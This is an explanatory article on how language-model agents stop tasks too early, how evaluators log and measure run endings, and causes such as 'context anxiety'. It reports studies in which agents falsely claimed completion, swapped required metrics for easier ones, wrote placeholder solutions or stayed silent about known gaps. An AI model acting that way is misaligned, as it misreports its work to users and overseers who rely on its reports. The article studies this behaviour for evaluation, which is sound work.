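# Premature stopping and low persistence in language-model agents

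## What counts as stopping too early

Language-model agents often end a task before they have finished it. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. It can answer a question by itself, but repairing software or analysing a data set takes repeated actions, each based on the results of the last, so developers run the model in a loop. An *agent* is a language model in such a loop. It calls tools (a command line, a file editor, a web search), reads the results and decides what to do next. Some agents now work for hours on one assignment. Others, given the same time, declare the problem hopeless, falsely report success, ask a question that nobody will answer, or stop after a first version.

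This fault is usually called premature stopping. The tendency behind it is low persistence, where *persistence* means the tendency to keep working until the task is complete. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 kinds of exception in agents' work, including "Stopping Too Early", which they classed as possible in both planning and execution.

### The agent loop and its endings

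The software around the model, which developers call a *harness* or scaffold, runs the loop, supplies the tools and controls what happens when the model stops. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the end.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the cycle for its own harness. The harness sends the model the instruction, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The harness runs the calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back. Each such pass is a turn. In Anthropic's example, the model is told to fix the failing tests for one file. In the first turn it runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second it reads the two relevant files, and in the third it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth it reports the fix in one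 sentence and calls no tool.

GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the Copilot coding agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical": the loop continues as long as the model calls tools and stops when a reply contains no tool call. The harness does not inspect the code, so replies of "all fixed", "I am stuck" and "shall I continue?" all end a run in the same way. GitHub therefore uses one signal to show that the loop has ended and a separate one that appears only when the model has explicitly marked the task as complete.

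A run can also end this way by accident. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page on the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute, models sometimes write that they are going to call a tool and then don't call it. The institute's standard agent therefore has a submit tool, which the model calls to end the run. If the model replies without calling any tool, it gets a message asking it to continue or submit. A submit call is better evidence than a reply without a tool call that the model meant to finish, but it is not evidence that the work is complete.

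A run can also end for two reasons outside the model. The first is that it reaches a cap set by the evaluators. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* covers caps on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. The cap on tokens, called the *token budget*, is the most text a run may read and write before the harness cuts it off. The harness then scores whatever the agent has produced so far, nearly always as incorrect. With a cap of two turns, Anthropic's example run would have stopped before the edit. The second reason is a software crash, which ends the run with an error.

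### Early stops and their forms

An *early stop* happens when an agent chooses to stop while the task is unfinished, budget remains and permitted useful work is still possible. Crashes and cut-offs don't count because the agent did not choose them. An agent that stops after reporting that it needs a password it isn't allowed to look for doesn't count either. Stopping is sometimes correct, and it can save tokens. In *BAGEN* (2026), ending the runs that the model itself judged infeasible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

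It is hard to establish whether an agent could have done more useful work after it stopped, because nobody sees the rest of the run. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined this indirectly using 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended 66% of the runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. For each early ending, they looked for other runs by the same model on the same task that had nearly the same score at that moment and were still going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark, FrontierSWE. The runs that continued may have differed from the ones that ended in ways the score does not show, but the gains suggest that agents stop while they could still improve their scores.

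The simplest form of stopping too early is giving up. Suppose an agent has to get a project's tests running, and the first installation command fails because a package is missing. The agent reports that the environment is broken and stops, although it could have installed the package itself.

*False completion* is an early stop in which the agent reports that the task is done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) tracked a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the project, so the new work never reached the pull request.

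Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents stop too early on work they can plainly do. They asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit into the *context window*, the amount of text a model can consider at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The test was lenient, since a single line unique to a file counted as reading it. Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and a further 27.5% ended without any mention of the unread files.

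An agent can also do an easier version of the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that some agents wrote placeholder or mock solutions, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose them. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks. An automated judge found that in 68.1% of the 800 runs, the agent had made a subtler substitution, replacing the required metric with one it could hit.

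One of their cases is borderline. The score was the mean over six equation problems, and one problem, at −12.1, pulled the mean down. The agent correctly identified that problem in its log as the dominant one. After one failed attempt at it, the agent switched to a problem on which it already beat the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. The run continued, so this was not an early stop, but the agent had given up on the problem that most affected the mean.

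An agent can stop too early by waiting for confirmation, even though asking may seem polite. For example, it might write a sound plan for moving a database, ask whether it should proceed, and end its turn. In an unattended run, no one will reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* includes a sample response that comes close to stopping this way. The user's message contains only a garbled error name. The model answers that the report is too vague to start debugging right away and lists what it needs to find out, but in the same turn it also calls a tool to list the project's files. Without that call, a simple agent loop would have ended with a request for details.

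The remaining form is finishing with most of the budget unspent, which is identified from how much of the budget the agent used, not from what it wrote. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used a median of 21% of their time on AutoLab. Early finishes were already a known problem on PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. The forms overlap a good deal. Zheng and colleagues found that when agents chose to stop on AutoLab, they claimed completion 86.7% of the time and mentioned the time in only 3.4% of cases.

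An agent can be right to stop with budget left, as in Anthropic's example run, where it had three failing tests to fix and fixed them. Whether unspent budget counts against an agent depends on how much work the task required, which instructions seldom state.

### The effort norm

The instruction "Fix this bug" gives an agent a goal but doesn't specify how long to try, whether to look for the same bug elsewhere, or how sure to be before stopping. The agent also needs an *effort norm*, the stated or assumed standard for how much work a task deserves and when it may end.

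In a chat, a short answer is often the right one, because the user reads it within seconds and can ask for more. The same answer does badly on a test that rewards the best result within a budget. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, says the model may hand control back to the user too soon unless instructed otherwise. According to the guide, a few reminders, including one to keep going until the problem is solved, take the model out of a "chatbot-like state" and make it a more "eager" agent. This is a vendor's account of an older model, but the AutoLab figures come from much newer ones, so the habit of answering as if in a chat may well have persisted.

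AutoLab's scoring shows what the other norm looks like. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, start each task from a program that is correct but deliberately poor. For tasks about speed the score is

½ · log(starting time ÷ achieved time) ÷ log(starting time ÷ reference time),

with limits at 0 and 1, where the reference is a solution by a human expert. Take a program that needs 100 seconds at the start and 1 second in the expert's version. An agent that brings it down to 10 seconds has made it ten times faster, which would delight most chat users, and it scores 0.25. Matching the expert brings 0.5. Short of the maximum, no point on this scale means "done", so every early exit may give away part of the score. Across 17 models, Xu and colleagues found that the main predictor of the result was persistence in measuring, editing and measuring again, and not the quality of the first attempt.

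A prompt can set a high standard of quality without specifying how much work to do. For example, the default prompt of UK AISI's agent describes an assistant trying to submit "the best possible answer". Leaving the amount of work unspecified does not always lead to short runs. Anthropic warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can keep an agent busy for a long time.

### Why the problem grows with task length

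Short tasks hide premature stopping. Suppose that at every turn there is a chance *h* that the agent stops wrongly. It gets through one turn with probability 1 − *h*, through two turns with (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and through *n* turns with

(1 − *h*)^*n*.

If *h*, the chance of a wrong stop on each turn, is 1%, about 99% of one-turn tasks avoid a wrong stop, but only 37% of 100-turn tasks and 13% of 200-turn tasks do. After 69 turns, half of the runs have stopped wrongly. For 90% of 200-turn runs to avoid a wrong stop, *h* would have to fall to about 0.05%, which a test made of short tasks would hardly detect.

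The table gives the share of runs that escape under three assumptions about the risk.

| Turns | 1% at every turn | 0.1% at every turn | 2% per turn on half of the tasks, 0% on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 68% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 57% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 51% |

A constant chance of stopping, independent from one turn to the next, is a simplification, and the last column shows one way it misleads. The average risk in the first turn is again 1%, but the risky tasks soon lose most of their runs, so the surviving runs come mainly from the safe tasks. Agents then seem to become less likely to stop as a run goes on, although the risk within each task has not changed.

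Research on how success falls with task length has the same ambiguity, though it counts failures of every kind, not only wrong stops. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. Ord dropped this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk declines during a task. Zhao then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that curves of success against task length cannot show how the risk changes during a task. The same curve can come from a falling risk, a rising risk, or a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk.

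The formula is still roughly accurate as a description. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a geometric decline, the shape of (1 − *h*)^*n*, was the best fit in 28 of 36 model-task pairs. In the rest, success followed a threshold or cliff shape, and strong models stayed near perfect until some critical length.

Evidence about stops suggests that the chance of stopping is not constant across a run. On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, agents tend to end a run right after submitting work, whether or not it improved the score. *Compiled Agency* (2026), which followed coding agents as they wrote programs to play games, found that sessions that had not yet plateaued ended at a transcript length characteristic of the model. Such an agent might be unlikely to stop during the first hundred turns and then very likely to stop within the next thirty. The constant-chance calculation explains why long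 tasks suffer most, but it is a poor way to predict how a particular agent will do on long tasks from its stops on short ones.

### Unable to go on, or stopping by default

An agent may stop early because it can't make further progress or because it stops by default, and an evaluator should respond differently to each. In the first case, the agent has run out of ideas or lost track of the work too badly to recover, so a larger budget wouldn't help. In the second, it still has plenty left to try but ends with a tidy report, as it usually does when nobody has asked for more. A low score then understates what the model can do, and changing the instructions or the harness may recover part of the difference.

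The score alone is not enough to tell the two apart. Among the seven models that Zheng and colleagues compared on AutoLab, GPT-5.5 gained the least per unit of available budget but the second most per unit of time worked. Gains tend to be largest early on, which raises the rate per unit of time for a model that stops early. But between 5% and 20% of the budget, the two models that stopped earliest still did well, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5.5 third. Their recorded runs don't show whether either could have kept up that pace for the rest of the budget.

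## Recording how runs end

To tell whether an agent stops too early, an evaluator has to log how each run ended and compare the agent's final message with the work it produced. Pass/fail results are not enough, because a run that the agent abandoned after five minutes and a run that the harness cut off after ten hours both count as failures.

### What to log

The first entry in the log should record whether the agent, the harness or a crash ended the run. The log should also record the exact cause, including any cap the run reached.

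The second entry is *budget use*, the share of its budget that a run has used when it ends. If a run has caps on both tokens and time, the log should include both shares, because an agent that waits for a long computation uses hours but hardly any tokens.

The evaluator also needs the final message, word for word, and a copy of the files or database as the agent left them. The evaluator then checks the message against that copy, which is easiest if the agent has to state its claim in a fixed form. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The tool that ends a run has a true-or-false field for success, and a hidden program checks what happened to the objects without showing the agent the result.

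Without such a field, someone has to classify the messages. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulated the work of a patient advocate, who deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers to get a patient the care a doctor has recommended. Two reviewers, who saw neither the model nor the grade, labelled the summary at the end of each run. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About a third of the summaries mixed finished and open work, and the researchers left those out of their count of claims. A fixed field avoids this work, but it reduces a mixed report to a yes or a no.

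The evaluator can then sort the failures by whether the agent gave up, wrongly reported that it had finished, asked a question that nobody would answer, or did an easier version of the task. Runs that were cut off or crashed go into separate groups.

### Four measures and an invented example

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 200 runs with a cap on tokens. It succeeds in 80 and fails in 120. Of the failed runs, 70 end because the agent stops, 45 hit the token cap and 5 crash. In the 70 failed runs that it stops, the agent claims completion 28 times, asks a question 12 times and admits 30 times that the work is unfinished. It also claims completion in all 80 successes.

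| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures ended by the agent | failures the agent ended ÷ all failures | 70 ÷ 120 = 58% |
| Budget use at the stop | median over the failures the agent ended | for example 30% |
| False completion rate | false claims of completion ÷ all claims of completion | 28 ÷ 108 = 26% |
| Share of runs that end in a question | runs whose last message asks for input ÷ all runs | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% |

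Any report of a false completion rate should state the denominator. The same 28 runs are 26% of all completion claims, 23% of all failures and 40% of the failures that the agent ended. A user can judge from the first figure how far to trust the word "done". Published studies use different denominators, so their percentages are often not comparable.

The agent scored 80 out of 200, or 40%. If all 70 of the failed runs that it ended had succeeded, it would have scored 75%, so early stops can explain at most 35 percentage points of the lost score. Some of the 70 runs may have had no permitted useful work left, in which case they were not early stops. Others would have failed in another way if they had continued. Resuming the runs would show how many could have succeeded.

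The real gain from preventing premature stops can be far below this limit. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from checkpoints known to be unfinished but recoverable. With a controller built around a critic, 40 of 66 runs stopped prematurely. With a rule that allowed stopping only when there was evidence of completion, none did. But the agent recovered in only 18 of the 66 runs under that rule, and 17 of those 18 went on to a completion that the evidence supported.

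### Counts from real runs

Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each of 47 cases, for a total of 1,974 runs. Each run had a cap of 150 actions, and the prompt showed how many remained. Agents missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 runs. They ended 744 of these runs (71%) themselves, while 219 reached the cap. Only 3% of the 744 contained no attempt to change anything in the simulated case, so the agents had usually begun the work before stopping.

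Applying the arithmetic from the invented example to 744 of 1,974 runs gives an upper limit of 38 points. Vasudevan and colleagues doubt that more budget would help models that stop early, and think the main obstacle is finding a route to the outcome. When they gave two models a verified route, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2.

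This does not rule out low persistence. In these cases an agent finds the route largely by contacting more parties and asking more questions, and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged only 46 actions. All 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the cap. It may have stopped because it saw no route, but it may also have missed the route by stopping its search too early.

Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. The rate was 12% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

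Lyu and colleagues show how cut-offs distort this measure. The table covers the failed attempts by three combinations of model and harness. Every attempt without a claim had reached a limit on tool calls or time.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Agent claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
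| Agent admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| False claims, share of all failures | 15% | 34% | 27% |
| False claims, share of failures with a claim | 18% | 48% | 48% |

When cut-off attempts are left out, Claude Opus 5 is no more honest in Claude Code than in the reference harness. It seems more honest in Claude Code when measured against all failures because it reached the end less often there. Claude Sonnet 5 is an extreme case, since it made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, 69 of which ended at a limit. A low count of false claims would therefore be almost no evidence of its honesty.

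*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) has the largest count, covering 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program checks whether the database ended up in the right state. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" marked an honest failure. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

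False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may reduce false claims, but only one domain had it, with 15 cases. The share of false success varied more between models than between the airline and retail tasks, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

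On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email and shopping, Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures. The models were much older, and the count includes only failures in which the agent recorded a verdict. Including the 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording one would have lowered the share considerably.

None of these studies gives a separate figure for runs that end in a question. Advani's sorting rule counts "shall I proceed?" as an honest failure, which is fair as a judgment of honesty but hides the stops that a clearer instruction might prevent most easily. An evaluator interested in early stops should label runs that end in a question separately.

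### Progress reports during a run

Some harnesses ask the model during a run whether work remains and use the answer to decide whether to continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether such reports can be trusted. In one example, the task required an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5, called the tool that declares the task done, and the run ended.

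The main test used the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag in more than 90% of cases before they had changed anything, in only 6–12% when the task was partly done, and in 87–89% after completion.

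Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the task had already passed, and only 10–18% claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but in only 48% of cases after completion, where its errors were reports of unfinished work. A harness that relied on its tags would tend to keep it running too long.

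In a second test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was just as unfinished as before. Because the test made both changes at once, it can't separate their effects. A model might also reasonably take "completed" to mean that its own part was over, so such a report can be called false only if the instruction specifies whose work it covers.

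On longer tasks, an agent's reports of its progress can differ greatly from its results. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent running GPT-5 the starting code of five machine-learning papers and asked it to beat the existing methods. Each run had a budget of 12 hours and $10. Over 15 runs, the agent completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks and beat the best existing method on the main sub-task only once. In another run, given a hint about the published solution, it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395. It made such statements after changing code or launching a job, before any test had confirmed them.

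*ResearchGym* also reports an average cost of $4.31 for the main sub-task of each run. That is 43% of the budget, but it leaves out the rest of the run, so it doesn't show how much of the budget the agent had left when it stopped. Giving the best run on each task more money and time did not improve the results.

It also helps to record how much of the task the agent had done when it falsely reported success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) measured this for ten models controlling agents in simulated physical environments. Depending on the model, 65–88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress on any part of the goal. When agents reported success correctly, they did so within about two steps of meeting the goal.

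An agent can also mislead by omission. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, studied this in data preparation. They describe a file that lists all the companies in a stock index in a single field for each date. An agent that reads only the first name in that field produces a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the index.

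The benchmark has ten families of tasks and uses programs to score the data and the warnings separately. An agent can therefore fail by delivering correct data without mentioning a known gap, or by describing the gap but computing the wrong values. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the relevant problems by default and 90% when the harness had it plan for such problems first. Its average task score also rose by about a quarter. The model could evidently notice many of the problems it didn't mention by default.

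### Early stops in failure taxonomies

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined seven frameworks in which several agents share a task. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure, including premature termination. According to the breakdown in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), premature termination accounts for 6.2% of the recorded failures, and the opposite fault, not recognising when to stop, accounts for 12.4%. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now several generations old.

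Premature stopping accounts for an even smaller share in a newer count. In their 800 research runs, Fei and colleagues recorded 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns. Stopping early and two related patterns, polishing one approach and continuing with a failed one, together made up about 3% of these instances. In the most frequent pattern, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down and then reported the conclusion unchanged. This was also an early stop if budget remained and the flaw was repairable, but in the taxonomy it counts as failed self-review.

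These small shares are compatible with the 71% that Vasudevan and colleagues found, because a log of endings gives each run one label, while a taxonomy can record a dozen faults in the same run, only one of which is the ending.

The categories also differ in what they include. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tested whether agents could operate desktop programs for blind users, reports "termination failures" in 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%). This category includes both agents that stopped too early and agents that kept going without effect, so the figure isn't a rate of early stops. In one case, the agent had already added the new sheet to a spreadsheet but kept adding more.

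*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses one formal check for premature termination and another for failing to stop. A run fails the first if its last output does not meet the requirements for ending, and the second if the agent keeps acting after giving its final answer. The first check does not account for what ended the run, so it could count a run that the harness cut off as premature termination. It therefore needs to be used with a log of how each run ended.

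### Errors in measurement

Evaluators often use a second model as a grader because reading transcripts takes so long. Advani tested how well five such graders could tell false successes from real ones. Each grader's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No grader scored above 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification. The graders rated runs with confident closing language as more complete, regardless of what had happened in the database.

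The graders were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on unseen tasks. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best grader. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when moved from airline to retail tasks or vice versa.

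Access to the work helps a model grader. Fei and colleagues compared two graders with human experts on 50 runs. One read only the transcript, and the other could also open the files and run the code. The second grader agreed more closely with the experts (a kappa of 0.75, versus 0.53 for the first) and identified more of the experts' findings (80.7% versus 63.5%). It also used a structured rubric, so file access may not explain the whole gain.

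Impossible tasks are another source of error. If no solution exists, an agent that says so and stops has behaved correctly, but the log records a failed run that the agent ended with budget left. Vasudevan and colleagues checked for this by having a program find a solution to every case and then replay it using only the tools and information available to the agent. They repeated the check whenever they added delays, deadlines or misleading contacts. Where such a check is impractical, a success by any model on the same task is at least evidence that the task can be solved.

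A stop imposed by the harness can look like the agent's choice. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), for example, uses "early stop" for a run that reached its maximum number of steps (30 by default), which is almost the reverse of the term's usual meaning.

A missing signal can also be mistaken for low persistence. Wang and colleagues ran one harness that relied on a progress marker in the model's replies. The model claimed completion too soon in 1.6% of runs, while 22.7% ended because the marker was missing. Attributing all of these endings to low persistence would be wrong in most cases.

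Formatting can also cause a claim to be recorded incorrectly. GPT-6 Astra wrapped its progress tags in an extra layer of code, so the same study's strict parser scored all of them as wrong. With the wrapper removed, nearly all the tags from before and during the work were correct. Chen and Arifuzzaman found a submission that contained the required warning but failed because of an extra layer around it.

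A run can use little of its budget and still succeed. In *BABA-Bench*, the runs that reached every outcome within the rules took 56 steps, or 37% of the 150-action cap, so stopping that early is normal there. Runs that broke a rule on the way took 80. It is better to compare a run's length with that of successful runs on the same task. A failed run that ended at half their usual length deserves a closer look.

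High budget use can make a run look more persistent than it was. In one *ResearchGym* run, a training job crashed and its log file stopped changing at 12:57. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the file at least six times, noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, and decided that the output was probably delayed. The run used hours of its budget, but almost nothing happened in it. Counting the actions that changed a file or a result, alongside hours and tokens, would reveal such runs.

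## Finding out why an agent stopped

A log shows how a run ended but not why. Suppose an agent stops a ten-hour task after two hours and writes "the main work is complete". It may have overrated its work, assumed that its context window was nearly full, or ended the task the way it ends a chat. If asked, the agent will give a reason, but that reason may have little to do with what caused the stop. A more informative test is to change one condition, rerun the same tasks several times, and compare the endings and scores.

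| Possible cause | Typical sign in the transcript | Single change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of handing back to a user | The last message asks for approval or offers next steps | State that nobody will reply during the run |
| Belief that the task is impossible or the score already at its best | "This cannot be improved further", after few attempts | State, truthfully, that a solution or a better score exists |
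| Wrong belief about remaining space | Remarks about limits, early summaries, hurried last steps | Enlarge the context window but cut the run off at the same number of tokens as before |
| Lenient judgement of its own work | A claim of success after a superficial check or none | Let a separate checker decide whether the run may end |
| Training that rewards brevity | Nothing specific, but short runs on many kinds of task | Train two copies of one model with different rewards |

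Only someone who can train the model can run the last test. The causes can also combine, since training may have produced the habit of asking or the lenient judgement. A general instruction to keep going is a poor test because it could counteract several of these causes at once. If it lengthens the runs and raises the scores, the agent was probably stopping by default, but the evaluator still doesn't know which default was responsible.

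### Handing back to a user

One of the 800 research runs that Fei and colleagues examined is a clear example of this habit. The agent, running Qwen3.7-Max, wrote down a hypothesis, a way to disprove it and an alternative it had rejected. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it said the first stage was complete and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." It had written no code, and the run scored zero.

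*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) suggests how often an agent can stop to ask whether it should proceed. Agents had to write 104 Python libraries from written specifications, with no cap on turns and no user to answer them. In 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 never called the tool that marks the work as finished, compared with 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 tended to set up the file structure, for example, and then ask whether to proceed. It averaged 78 turns and passed 21.7% of the tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 182 turns and passed 39.9%.

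The 84.5% also includes any runs that timed out. The benchmark's explanation, that GPT-5 was tuned to work alongside a person, is based on reading individual cases. Rerunning the tasks with one added sentence saying that nobody will answer would test that explanation directly.

### Believing that nothing more can be done

An agent that believes a task is hopeless, or that its score can't be beaten, may stop even if it has been told that nobody will reply. This belief usually appears in the transcript, and the evaluator has to check whether it is true and whether correcting it changes how the run ends. An experiment on re-prompting, covered under "Making an agent continue after it stops", varies this belief.

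Giving an agent a solution is a much stronger change than correcting its belief about whether the task can be solved. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave agents a verified route through each patient's case, the agents learned both that the case was solvable and how to solve it, and the large gain could have come from either. Telling the agents only that a safe route existed would test whether knowing the case was solvable is enough to produce the gain.

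Vasudevan and colleagues also changed two other settings, one at a time. With less reasoning, the share of runs that reached every outcome within the rules fell by 19 percentage points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and by 27 for Muse Spark 1.2. Removing the delays, deadlines and misleading contacts also lowered the shares, by 7.8 and 11.3 points, so those obstacles probably aren't why the agents left cases unfinished. These figures are all based on success rates, so an evaluator who wants to explain stops should also compare how the runs ended.

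### Context anxiety

The best-documented case concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, adopted it at once. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its end-to-end test scores by 12%. But it behaved so differently from earlier models that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design.

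Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Cognition found the model began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the limit of its context window. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished with plenty of space remaining. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. This behaviour became known as *context anxiety*, a label that describes what the model does and need not imply that it feels anything.

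To remedy this, Cognition switched on a mode with a window of one million tokens but still capped use at 200,000, and normal behaviour returned. An agent that has used 150,000 tokens has filled 75% of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one, and in both cases it can use another 50,000 before the cap. The remedy therefore changed how much space the agent appeared to have without changing how much it could use, as a test of this cause requires. The evidence is still informal. Nolan gives no count of runs, and the million-token mode may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

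Anthropic encountered the same behaviour in its harness for long coding tasks. A common way to free up space in the context window is *compaction*, in which a summary replaces earlier parts of the run and the same agent continues. Sonnet 4.5 still stopped too early with compaction alone, so Anthropic used *context resets*, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a written handover from the previous agent. The resets worked, but they made the harness slower, more complex and more expensive, and the handover had to contain everything the next agent needed.

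Anthropic then tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone and that the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's longer account says only that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. For its next harness, Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

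The harness stayed the same, so this comparison shows that context anxiety depends on the model, and that a long task and a filling window are not enough to produce it. But two models differ in many ways, including size, training data and rewards, and any of these could explain the change. Opus 4.5 may have estimated its remaining space better, or reacted less to the same estimate.

The success of the resets doesn't isolate the cause either, because a reset empties the context window, removes the earlier conversation and supplies a list of next steps all at once. Anthropic also used resets to address a separate problem, the loss of coherence as the window fills. Of the two companies' changes, Cognition's use of a larger window with the old cap on usage is the most specific test of whether an agent stops because it misjudges how much space it has left.

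Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied a related behaviour under controlled conditions, although in single answers and not in agent runs. Six models had to write out solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With *n* discs, the shortest solution has

2^*n* − 1

moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 12 discs need 4,095. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model gave up and wrote that the full answer would be too long. This applied to 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model in which Cognition had observed the behaviour was the second least affected of the six.

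Some of the refusals were probably correct. By the study's figures, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, or roughly 102,000 tokens for 12 discs, but its output was capped at 64,000. The automatic detector's labels are also noisy. People checked 50 transcripts and found that it had flagged about a fifth of those without context anxiety and missed a fifth of those with it.

After each answer, Igbinedion and colleagues also asked the model how many tokens the answer had taken. The estimates were 24% too high when the model's output had included a complaint about length and 19% too low otherwise. The team interprets the overestimates as a reason for giving up, but an estimate made afterwards can't show what the model would have estimated beforehand.

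Their training experiment gives better evidence about cause. They trained one copy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on only the correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length, and another copy on all correct solutions. They then tested both on disc counts that were absent from the filtered training data. With 5 discs, the original model solved 77% of the puzzles, the filtered copy 83%, and the unfiltered copy 47%. The filtered training also cut the rate of detected complaints from 28% to 12%. Each score comes from only 30 puzzles, so the filtered copy solved just two more than the original model. The gap between the two copies is much larger, which suggests that removing the complaints from the training data mattered.

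A model told that it is running out of tokens does not always do worse work. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes an informal test of Sonnet 4.5 on five short tasks. Telling the model that it had about 500 tokens left, when it had far more, made its plans about 35% shorter relative to its code, but every answer was still correct. The test used single replies, ten per task, so it is weak evidence about work that lasts for hours.

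The same article describes research on activity inside Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in April 2026. The team found that a pattern it called the "desperate" vector became active as the model used up its token budget. When the team amplified the pattern, the model wrote broken code and took shortcuts. This is evidence that an internal response to scarcity can lower the quality of work, but not that it makes agents stop early.

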